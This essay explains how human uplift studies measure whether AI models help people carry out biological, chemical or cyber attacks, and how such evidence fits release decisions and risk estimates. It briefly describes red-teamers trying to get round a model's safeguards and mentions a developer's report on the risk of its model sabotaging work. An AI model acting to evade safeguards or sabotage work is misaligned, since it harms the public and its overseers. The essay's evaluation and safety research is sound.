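# Matching evidence of AI uplift to the decision it informs

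## What an uplift study measures

A human uplift study measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give some participants the system, withhold it from others, set everyone the same task and compare the results. Most of these studies concern large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some test for benefits, such as faster programming or better legal work, while others test for dangers, above all whether an LLM could help an untrained person carry out a biological or computer attack. Developers and governments draw on the studies of danger when deciding how freely to release a model.

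The method comes from medicine, where the randomised controlled trial is the standard way to find out whether a treatment works. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) use "human uplift study" for randomised trials of AI access and for closely related studies that lack full randomisation. The 16 studies they discussed with practitioners ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

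### From question to result

A usable question specifies the AI system, its users, the task and what those users would otherwise rely on. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked whether LLMs help biology novices solve problems relevant to biosecurity better than the internet alone does. Of the 57 people they recruited, ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had technical backgrounds and could program.

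Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the harmful one. Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of problems that people can work through at a computer, and allowed up to 13 hours for the most involved. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt procedures in a physical laboratory that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

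Researchers then randomly assign who gets the AI system. If participants chose for themselves, those who picked AI might already be more skilled or motivated, so their higher scores would be weak evidence about the system. Random assignment tends to balance such differences across the groups, and does so more reliably as the groups grow. Hong and colleagues randomised all their participants. Zhang and colleagues randomised the 47 technical participants, while the other ten alternated between working with and without LLMs. Alternation compares each person's assisted and unassisted work, which removes the effect of differences in talent, but participants can still carry what they learn on an assisted task into the next unassisted one.

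The control condition is what the comparison group is allowed to use. In both studies, it was the ordinary internet without LLMs. Enforcing this takes some effort because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. Zhang and colleagues had control participants search through Google's "Web" tab, which omits those answers, and their platform logged every LLM call.

The outcome is whatever the researchers score. Zhang and colleagues scored accuracy. The authors who ran the sessions could see the answers to only two published question sets, so they could hardly steer participants towards the right ones. In the laboratory trial, the assessors did not know which group a participant belonged to.

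The last component of an uplift study is the comparison between people with and without the AI system. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 2.63 to 6.87. The usual comparison keeps participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the AI system much, so it measures the effect of access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to separately report the effect among people who use the system.

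### Ratio and difference

Suppose that 5% of participants succeed at a task without AI and 15% succeed with it. The uplift ratio is performance with AI divided by performance without it:

15% ÷ 5% = 3

The uplift difference is performance with AI minus performance without it:

15% − 5% = 10 percentage points

The same ratio of success rates can correspond to very different numbers of additional successes. If AI raises the success rate from 5% to 15%, the ratio is 3 and the difference is 10 percentage points, or 100 more successes among 1,000 people who try. A rise from 0.5% to 1.5% has the same ratio, but the difference is 1 percentage point, or 10 more successes. A high starting rate also limits the ratio. If people already succeed 60% of the time without AI, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67, however good the AI system is. Readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference if a study reports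 both success rates.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it as the main measure of harmful uplift, partly because it has no unit and so can be compared across tasks that are scored differently. The ratio works better for success rates than for grades, because with grades it depends on the number at which the scale starts. If experts grade plans from 1 to 5 and AI access raises the average from 2 to 4, the ratio is 2. If they relabel the same scale 0 to 4, the averages become 1 and 3, and the ratio becomes 3 for the same plans.

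If nobody succeeds without AI and 15% succeed with it, the difference is 15 percentage points, but the ratio is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite and call it a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the system has turned an incapable person into a threat and needs the closest scrutiny. However, a small control group can have no successes by chance. If the true success rate without AI were 5%, a control group of 20 people would have no successes more than a third of the time.

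### Control condition and baseline

Both figures depend on what the control group had. If the researchers in the first example had given the control group an older AI model, and 10% had succeeded with it, the ratio for the new model would have dropped from 3 to 1.5. The ratio of 3 measures what the new model adds to the internet, while the ratio of 1.5 measures what it adds to the older model. A reader needs to know what the control group had to tell which of these a study measured.

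Paskov and colleagues distinguish a control condition from a baseline. A control condition supports one study's causal claim, while a baseline is a reference point for comparing uplift across studies or over time. Zhang and colleagues' study has both. Its control condition is novices with only the internet. Its baseline is the scores of experts who worked without LLMs, which were available for four of the problem sets. Novices with LLMs beat the experts on three of those four. The expert scores help readers judge how much the improvement matters, but they cannot show what caused it, because experts differ from novices in many ways besides access to AI.

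Other writers use "baseline" less carefully. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that some use it for the control group and others for a measurement of the same participants before the trial. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account of testing at UK AISI (now the British government's AI Security Institute), also counts the scores of other AI models as baselines.

### Four kinds of validity

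A study can go wrong in several largely unrelated ways. Shadish, Cook and Campbell sorted these into four kinds in a 2002 framework that is now common across the social sciences.

| Kind | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Do the tasks, measures and conditions represent what the study claims to measure? | For one virology task, Zhang and colleagues handed participants the key scientific paper. The scores therefore reflect skill at interpreting a paper more than skill at finding the right literature. |
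| Internal validity | Did access to the AI system cause the difference between the groups? | Control participants who secretly consult an LLM blur the difference. Zhang and colleagues logged use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. |
| External validity | Does the result hold for other people, models, settings and dates? | Zhang and colleagues gave participants models from 2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Later models may add more. |
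| Statistical conclusion validity | Are the data sufficient, and the analysis sound, for the conclusion? | Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. If people with AI have a 15% chance of success, one group of ten in five will record no success at all. |

Strength in one part of a study's design does not make up for weakness in another. A large, well-randomised trial with a badly chosen measure gives what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question".

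Researchers differ in how they classify the gap between a proxy task and the real harmful task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a problem of external validity, while Paskov and colleagues put unrealistic tasks under construct validity. The second classification is more logical because a study needs to establish whether a task represents the danger at all before considering whether the result carries over to other people or later models.

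### What benchmarks and red-teaming measure

Most AI testing involves no trial of this sort. In a benchmark, researchers score the model itself, usually by machine, on a fixed set of questions or exercises. Benchmarks are quick and cheap, and researchers can repeat them on every new model. In red-teaming, experts probe a model as an attacker would, try to get round its safeguards and record what harmful help they can extract.

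A benchmark leaves out the user, but what a person achieves with a model also depends on asking the right questions, recognising a good answer and acting on it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, LLMs working alone often scored higher than novices who had LLMs to help them, so the novices were not getting as much from the models as they could have. Vaccaro and colleagues use a second ratio, which divides the performance of the person with AI by that of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. In Zhang and colleagues' study, this ratio was below 1 wherever the models alone scored higher, even though the novices scored several times higher with the models than without them.

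A benchmark score can therefore overstate what a user will achieve. It can also understate what they will achieve, because a person may question several models for hours, while many benchmarks score a single reply. Benchmark performance was also a poor guide to results in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues chose models for their performance on biology benchmarks, but found no significant difference between the groups in completing the core procedures.

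Red-teaming involves people using the model but rarely includes a comparison group. Without one, a red team that extracts dangerous instructions can't tell whether it could have found them with a search engine. Red-team members are also experts, so their success is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

Other kinds of expert judgement have the same gap. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes a project in which specialists from the security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into small tasks and compared how LLMs and experts performed on each. They concluded that LLMs might make novices more capable at a limited number of tasks. But they had no measurement of people working without an LLM, so the size of any improvement was a matter of opinion.

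Automated tests are still useful because uplift studies take a long time and cannot cover every danger. UK AISI uses uplift studies to learn what level of model capability should cause concern, then tracks that level with automated tests.

### The dispute over the word "uplift"

Organisations disagree about whose ability an uplift study measures. In 2024, UK AISI defined uplift evaluations in terms of "bad actors" carrying out harmful tasks. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, defines uplift more widely, as whether AI systems meaningfully enhance any user's ability to carry out tasks, relative to a "status quo".

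*Principles and Guidelines* lists further variants. On its reading, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI as uplift. Anthropic concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and does not define the method. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and uses it to mean a change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human user involved. These differences can mislead, because a model that scores the same as its predecessor would show no uplift in OpenAI's sense but might still make a novice far more capable than the internet alone would.

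The word "uplift" also presumes an improvement. Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer because some trials find none, and they cite a trial by Becker and colleagues on software developers' productivity. UK AISI warned in 2024 that LLMs make mistakes often enough that they may even reduce a novice's capability. *Principles and Guidelines* proposes replacing "human uplift study" with a plain description of the system, the people, the outcome and the comparison, and calling the result a "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero.

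The proposed term is more precise, but the older term is already established in policy debate, so Paskov and colleagues keep it. The arithmetic works the same way whether AI raises or lowers performance. If 15% of people succeed without AI and 5% succeed with it, the ratio is one third and the difference is minus 10 percentage points.

### Release gating and risk characterisation

Release gating means using evidence to decide whether a developer may release a model, and under what restrictions. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers further safeguards or a halt. A developer might set one in advance and run an uplift study to help judge whether a new model has reached it.

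Risk characterisation means estimating how likely and how large a harm is, and stating the uncertainty. The size of the uplift is one input to that estimate. Others include how many people would attempt the harm and what other obstacles they would face.

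## The decisions that uplift evidence informs

Release gating and risk characterisation each involve several decisions, and a study that suits one decision may not suit another. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to identify the decision before they design any test. In its example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help people attack critical infrastructure, and is worried only about attacks by software developers who work there. The evaluators can then skip tests of whether the system helps an attacker research the target from outside, because an insider already knows the target.

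The table below separates six decisions. A developer hosts a model when it runs the model on its own computers and lets users reach it through a website or a programming interface. It publishes a model's weights when it releases the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. False clearance means treating a model as below a capability threshold when it is actually above, and a false alarm is the reverse.

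| Decision | Exact question | Whose ability matters | Period covered | Costlier error | Reversible? | When due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a hosted model | Is the model above a threshold whose risks its safeguards do not cover? | Malicious users, including those who get round the safeguards | From launch until the developer retests or withdraws the model | False clearance | Largely, by withdrawing the model | Before launch |
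| Switch on stronger safeguards | Can the developer still rule out that the model is above the threshold? | The people whom the threshold covers, using the model without safeguards | As long as the model is in use | False clearance | Yes | Before launch, or as soon as doubts arise |
| Publish the weights | What could people do with the model after removing its safeguards and training it further? | Anyone, including experts who modify the model for others | Indefinite | False clearance | No | Before publication, which the developer can postpone |
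| Characterise risk for the public or a government | How likely and how large is the harm, and how uncertain is the estimate? | Everyone who might attempt the harm | A stated period, such as the months until the next report | Neither by default, since too high and too low both mislead | Yes, by correction, though readers may already have acted | On a schedule or on request |
| Set or revise a threshold | At what level of ability does the risk call for action? | The people in the threat scenario, with varying amounts of AI help | Until the next revision, across many models | A threshold that is too high | For future models only | Before the results that it will judge |
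| Start building safeguards | How soon might a model cross the threshold? | The people whom the threshold covers, using a model that does not exist yet | The time it takes to build and test the safeguards | Starting too late | Yes | That long before the expected crossing |

The entries for the worse error apply when the potential harm is as severe as a biological attack. For a milder harm, needlessly withholding a useful model could do more damage than releasing it.

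### Hosted models and published weights

A developer that wrongly clears a hosted model can withdraw it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* therefore treats misuse of such models in biology and computer security as relatively low-stakes, on the grounds that small-scale misuse will probably come first, and someone will notice it. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because the first misuse that anyone notices could be large. Withdrawing a model also leaves users with any instructions they have already obtained. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards, concentrates on capabilities whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

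A developer cannot recall published weights, and people who download them can strip out the safeguards and fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose). OpenAI therefore fits its tests to the access it plans to give. For example, if it plans to publish the weights, it fine-tunes the model before testing it. It also treats any round of testing as a lower bound on what people will eventually get out of a model, since they keep finding better ways to use it. A developer can retest a hosted model and tighten its safeguards, but a study that supports publishing weights has to allow in advance for years of better tools and techniques.

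Launch dates leave little time for a trial. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group can then ask for slower work, such as a laboratory study. Under this arrangement, an uplift study mainly serves to check whether the automated tests track real ability.

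A release decision can also depend on what competitors have released. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It may do so only if the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, requires the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the company's risk assessment if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. An uplift study can support such a comparison only if it has a control group that uses the competitor's model.

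### Building safeguards and switching them on

Developers can switch on safeguards with weaker evidence than they would need to declare a model dangerous, because they can loosen the safeguards later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the framework's highest level of computer security ability. It concluded only on 1 September that the model had reached that level. An uplift study with a wide confidence interval can be enough to justify switching on safeguards. If the interval runs from no effect to a very large one, the study has not shown any uplift, but it has not ruled out a dangerous amount either.

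False alarms still have drawbacks. OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Safeguards in biology can also block legitimate researchers, and Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the automated filters that screen requests. Gekker and colleagues add that if tests are too strict, people may stop trusting them and ignore a later, correct warning.

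The decision to start building safeguards comes earlier, often before the model exists. OpenAI begins once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. A single trial is poor evidence for this decision because it measures only one model, and developers need to know how fast ability is rising from one model to the next. They can learn this from repeated trials with the same baseline or, more cheaply, from automated tests that earlier trials have linked to a level of human performance.

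### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. OpenAI calls them High and Critical. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2, according to *CB Threat Models* and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Both documents summarize material in Anthropic's system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models.

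| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the model can do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, with equipment attached, make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention | Not stated |
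| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly help" them obtain and use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | "Functionally substitute" for a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

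Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026. OpenAI's dates from April 2025. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, but OpenAI was still judging Astra by the framework's thresholds in September.

OpenAI's High threshold refers to uplift over the tools people had in 2021. A control group with today's internet has better tools than that, so a study may measure less uplift than the threshold refers to. An uplift study also cannot test the second route to OpenAI's Critical level, in which the model works without a human user.

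Crossing each threshold has different consequences. At High, OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases the model. At Critical, it halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, so a false alarm there would be far more disruptive. Anthropic keeps its existing protections in place at CB-1 and extends them to more uses of the model at CB-2.

None of the four definitions specifies how large the uplift must be. "Meaningful" and "significantly" could describe a small improvement for many people or a large one for a few. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices (one in 10,000) or 100% of them. Readers may also mistake "significantly" for the statistical term, in which even a tiny effect is significant if the study is large enough.

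Vague limits are common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it will accept. The researchers cite "severe" and "acceptable" as examples of subjective wording, but "meaningful" and "significantly" are subjective too. The scores date from December 2025, before version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

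Developers have a reason to keep the wording loose. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Stelling and colleagues accept that such discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain. However, researchers can't work out how many participants they need until they know how large an effect they are looking for. Gekker and colleagues also want a threshold to be clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it, and would rather have any dispute while designing the evaluation than after seeing the results. A developer could meet both concerns by keeping the policy broad and setting a numerical threshold for each study.

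In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon note that their company, Google DeepMind and Meta also tie deployment to risk thresholds. They interpret such policies as largely requiring uplift to be "material" to count. They define material uplift as a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the range of the scale experts use to grade participants' attack plans. On a scale from 0 to 100%, that means 10 percentage points.

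Anyone can check the rule, but 10% of a grading scale does not correspond to any particular number of additional attacks. The result also does not transfer directly to another developer's threshold. Amazon's biology participants had taken at least one relevant course but had not finished a degree in the field, whereas Anthropic's CB-1 covers, for example, people with undergraduate science degrees.

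Revising a threshold can change which study a developer needs. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas, so a trial of such teams with and without the model would have been relevant. Under the new wording, researchers would have to compare a team with the model to one with a leading specialist. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that it revised the threshold to follow the threat more closely, while ConductAtlas reports that the company elsewhere called the change a clarification. Either way, a model that noticeably improves an expert-backed team without replacing a leading specialist might have crossed the old threshold but would fall short of the new one.

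### Above the line, or how large?

Established risk management treats the two questions separately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, and a later stage of risk evaluation, which compares that estimate with criteria set in advance. A capability threshold lets a developer compare the model's ability directly with a set level, without estimating harm. Gekker and colleagues favour these thresholds because experts are more likely to agree on whether a model has crossed them.

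Suppose a developer sets a threshold at an uplift of 10 percentage points. One study finds an uplift of 30 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 48. The whole interval is above the threshold, so the developer can act on the result. But among 1,000 people who attempt the task, the interval means 120 to 480 additional successes, which is too wide a range for a good estimate of harm. Another study finds an uplift of 10 points, with an interval of 8 to 12. That means 80 to 120 additional successes, which is precise enough for many risk estimates, but the developer can't tell whether the model is above or below the threshold.

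The two questions can also call for different test conditions. To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings, to approximate the most that an attacker could extract. If this version falls below the threshold, the safeguarded product probably does too. Estimating the risk from the released product requires testing the model as users will encounter it, along with evidence of how often attackers get past the safeguards. Results from the unrestricted version would overstate that risk if the safeguards work. A trial of the safeguarded product may find little uplift because the model refused to help, and would then be weak evidence about what people could do with published weights.

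The choice of participants also depends on the decision. Testing whether a model crosses a threshold defined for novices requires only novice participants, but a risk estimate has to cover everyone who might try to cause harm, because a small improvement among experts could add more danger than a large one among people who would still fail.

Anthropic's policy has shifted its focus from whether a model crosses a threshold towards how much risk it poses. Anthropic built the original 2023 version on "if-then" commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. The company also promised to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Since February 2026, the policy has centred on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months instead of with each new model. These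 reports estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

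### One study for both purposes

The distinction is hardest to maintain when a single document serves both purposes. A system card may cite a study as grounds for releasing a model and then use the same figures to describe the model's risk. Anthropic also uses its Risk Reports both to discuss whether it has crossed its thresholds and to estimate the remaining risk.

Amazon's study is a good test because Gupta and colleagues published a verdict alongside several measures of danger. Their 527 participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group wrote plans without the model, then revised them with its help in a second session. Another group never had access to the model, and a third had access from the start. The researchers could therefore measure how much the model helped people create plans separately from how much it helped them improve plans. Experts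 graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

To count as material, uplift had to meet the 10% rule for both creating and improving plans, and only the radiological results did. In chemistry, the model's help with the practical side of improving a plan fell just short of the threshold. For gating, that is the same as no effect, and the published table marks both with a cross. In a risk estimate, it would be a mistake to treat the near miss as zero.

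Requiring both effects causes a similar problem. In at least one field, the model significantly improved plans in one of the two comparisons and worsened them in the other. Requiring the results to agree reduces false alarms, but an attacker who gains from the model only when starting from scratch can choose to do that, so a risk estimate has to consider the two effects separately.

The study also reports experts' estimates of the chance that a model-assisted plan would achieve its goal of at least 100 casualties. The lowest of several averages for each type of attack was 21% for radiological, 11% for chemical and 2.6% for biological. These percentages do not measure uplift, because they include whatever participants could have achieved without the model. They are not direct measures of risk either, because the experts were judging plans that nobody carried out, in scenarios that supplied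 the weapon and the target, and the study did not estimate how many people would attempt such an attack.

Amazon then trained the model to resist the radiological requests that had caused concern and updated its content filters. In repeat tests, the model fell below the thresholds. The first round of tests worked as a gate because it identified a problem that Amazon addressed before wider release, but it did not measure the risk of the product that users received. Gupta and colleagues likewise write that their findings informed deployment decisions "rather than characterizing deployed model behavior".

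One study can still serve both purposes if its authors report enough. For a system card, they need to give the size and uncertainty of each effect, including those below the line, and state which version of the model participants used.

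## Why the standard of evidence depends on its use

As Amazon's near miss in chemistry illustrates, whether a study is good enough depends on what someone wants to do with the result.

### Validity belongs to a use

This idea is best known from educational testing. The American psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity* (1989) that validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on a test score. On this view, a test's validity depends on what its scores are used to infer or decide. A short arithmetic test may be good enough to decide which pupils get extra lessons, because a teacher who picks the wrong pupil can soon correct the mistake. The same scores would be a poor basis for refusing someone a university place.

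Michael Kane developed the idea into a method, set out in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). He asks test users to write out each step from a person's performance to the final decision, to check the steps, especially the doubtful ones, and to provide more support for more ambitious claims. The steps usually go from the performance to a score, then to how the person would do on similar tests, then to their ability outside the test, and finally to a decision.

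Using Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial to inform a decision about a model would take four inferences: from what each novice did at the bench to a score, from the participants to other novices, from safe procedures to making a dangerous virus, and from there to the decision. The first two are the same whether the developer plans to host the model or publish its weights. The last two differ because published weights can reach experts who retrain the model, and the trial tested only novices.

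How much a flaw in a study matters depends on the decision the study informs. For example, if control participants secretly consult an LLM, and LLMs help with the task, the measured uplift will be too small. A study that finds a large uplift anyway still supports a rule-in claim, since the true effect is probably larger. The same cheating could invalidate a rule-out claim, because a small measured uplift could hide a large true one.

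### Rudner's argument from the cost of error

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument for demanding more evidence when mistakes are more serious, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Critics of the idea that science involves ethics accepted that people make value judgements when they choose which problems to study, but regarded those choices as coming before the science itself. Rudner tried to show that value judgements are also part of testing a hypothesis:

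1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how serious, in ethical terms, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make ethical judgements in their role as scientists.

In an example from industrial quality control, Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People would want to be much surer about the drug. He also wonders what probability the Manhattan Project scientists required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever considered the question in that form.

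The claim that an LLM does not help novices make biological weapons resembles the claim about the drug, while the claim that it speeds up office work is closer to the one about belt buckles. A study of 50 people might be enough for a company choosing office software but far too small for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

Rudner also applies the argument to statistics. Researchers who test for a significant effect must first choose a significance level, and he quotes a textbook passage that calls the usual levels "nothing sacred". At the common 5% level, if an AI system has no effect, about one study in 20 will report a significant effect anyway. The convention limits this kind of false alarm, but not how often a study misses a real effect and wrongly clears the system.

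The consequences of a mistake affect how much evidence scientists need, but not what the evidence shows, so the argument does not allow them to believe what suits them. A developer that would lose money by withholding a model has no extra reason to think the model is safe.

### Should scientists report only probabilities?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). In his view, scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave acceptance to the people who have to act. One hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and the consequences of a mistake differ between them, so a scientist who accepts it cannot apply the right standard of evidence to all of them. An uplift study might inform a developer's release decision, a government's risk estimate and a rival's choice of safeguards. If the researchers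 report a 5% probability that the model is above a threshold, the developer, the government and the rival can each use that figure in their own decision.

Rudner had anticipated this objection. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgement. The reply is weak because people can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a separate hypothesis about it. A weather forecaster, for example, can give a 30% chance of rain without treating that figure as an established fact.

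Heather Douglas offers a better defence of Rudner's conclusion in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. She argues that the risk of error arises throughout research, including when scientists choose methods and decide what to record as data. By the time they can calculate a probability, they have already made many of the relevant judgements. Her best-known example, from *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), concerns the pollutant dioxin. Pathologists who examined the same slides years apart counted different numbers of tumours in the livers of exposed rats. Classing doubtful slides as tumours makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless chemical, while classing those slides as healthy makes regulators more likely to permit a dangerous one.

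Graders in an uplift study face the same problem with near successes. Suppose 14 of 100 people with AI clearly succeed at a task and 7 more nearly do, while 6 of 100 people without AI clearly succeed and 2 more nearly do. The uplift is 8 percentage points if near successes count as failures and 13 if they count as successes, so a developer with a threshold of 10 points would reach opposite verdicts depending on how they were graded.

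Researchers can follow Jeffrey's advice by publishing both figures. But ten such choices, each with two options, would produce 1,024 versions of the result, more than any reader could weigh. Researchers have to settle most of the choices themselves, and they can reasonably consider which mistakes would do the most damage.

Douglas also argues that, when judging a hypothesis, scientists may use values to decide whether the evidence is sufficient (an indirect role) but not as reasons to believe the hypothesis (a direct role). A grader uses values indirectly if she counts near successes because missing a danger would be worse than a false alarm, and directly if she counts them because she wants the model banned.

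Jeffrey's division of labour fits risk characterisation better than release gating. A risk estimate has many readers with different stakes, and its authors do not have to recommend any action. Separating the estimate from the decision also prevents people from counting the same caution twice. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 0.5% chance that a model is dangerous but reports 2% to be safe. An official who restricts models at 1%, a threshold that already allows for the severity of the harm, will then restrict this one, even though the analyst's actual estimate was below the threshold.

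Risk estimates still involve value judgements. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed, but contends that scientists who advise policymakers cannot avoid such judgements, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. For example, a government might ask for a rating of low, medium or high. An adviser whose estimate lies between two ratings has to choose one, and rounding down could be more dangerous than rounding up.

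In release gating, somebody has to accept or reject a hypothesis by a deadline. It can still help to have one team estimate the probability and another weigh the consequences. This division fails when the evaluators report only whether a model is above or below a threshold, because they have then chosen the standard of proof for the decision-maker.

### The decision rule

Decision theory gives a way to calculate that standard. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Human Decision Experiments*, by Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline, defines a decision problem as an unknown state of the world, signals about that state, a set of possible actions, and a rule that scores each action in each state. For a release decision, the unknown state is whether the model provides dangerous uplift, meaning uplift above the capability threshold. An uplift study is one of the signals.

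In the simplest case, the developer can either restrict the model or release it. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model provides dangerous uplift. Let *A* be the extra loss from a false alarm and *M* the extra loss from a false clearance, each compared with making the right decision.

A restriction is a mistake only if the model is not dangerous, so its expected cost is:

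(1 − *p*) × *A*

A release is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is:

*p* × *M*

The developer should restrict the model when releasing it has the higher expected cost:

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*A*

*pM* + *pA* > *A*

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

Suppose a false clearance is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so *M* = 99*A*. The developer should then restrict the model when *p* is above *A* / (100*A*), or 1%. If *p* is 2%, the expected loss is 1.98*A* from releasing the model and 0.98*A* from restricting it. If *p* is 0.5%, the expected loss is about 0.5*A* from releasing it and 1*A* from restricting it, so the developer should release it.

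| Cost of a false clearance | Restrict when the probability of dangerous uplift exceeds |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the cost of a false alarm | 80% |
| Equal to the cost of a false alarm | 50% |
| 9 times the cost of a false alarm | 10% |
| 99 times the cost of a false alarm | 1% |
| 999 times the cost of a false alarm | 0.1% |

The developer has to say how many needless restrictions would be as bad as one false clearance. It does not have to put a monetary value on a human life, because only the ratio of the two harms matters.

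The rule also explains how one study can justify different decisions about the same model. Suppose the probability of dangerous uplift is 5%. For a hosted model, a false clearance might be only nine times as harmful as a false alarm, so 5% is low enough to allow release. For published weights, it might be 99 times as harmful, so 5% is too high.

Less burdensome restrictions justify acting on weaker evidence. Suppose withholding a model is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 1%, but automated filters would prevent the same harm with a tenth of the burden. The developer should then switch on the filters whenever the probability exceeds about 0.1%.

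The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to obtain. To estimate the probability *p*, the developer has to combine the study with everything else it knows, so people who start with different views may end up with different probabilities. The probability *p* is different from the p-value that researchers report, which is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as theirs if the AI system had no effect. A study that finds no significant effect may therefore still leave *p* above the limit.

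The harm from a false clearance also varies, because a model slightly above the threshold would do less damage than one far above it. The developer can use an average, weighted by how likely each level of uplift is. If that average is a million times the harm from a false alarm, the limit on the probability that the model is above the threshold is about one in a million. No feasible study could show that the probability is that low, so a study would not affect the decision. An uplift study is useful for a release decision only if some plausible result would move the probability across the limit.

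### Context of use in drug regulation

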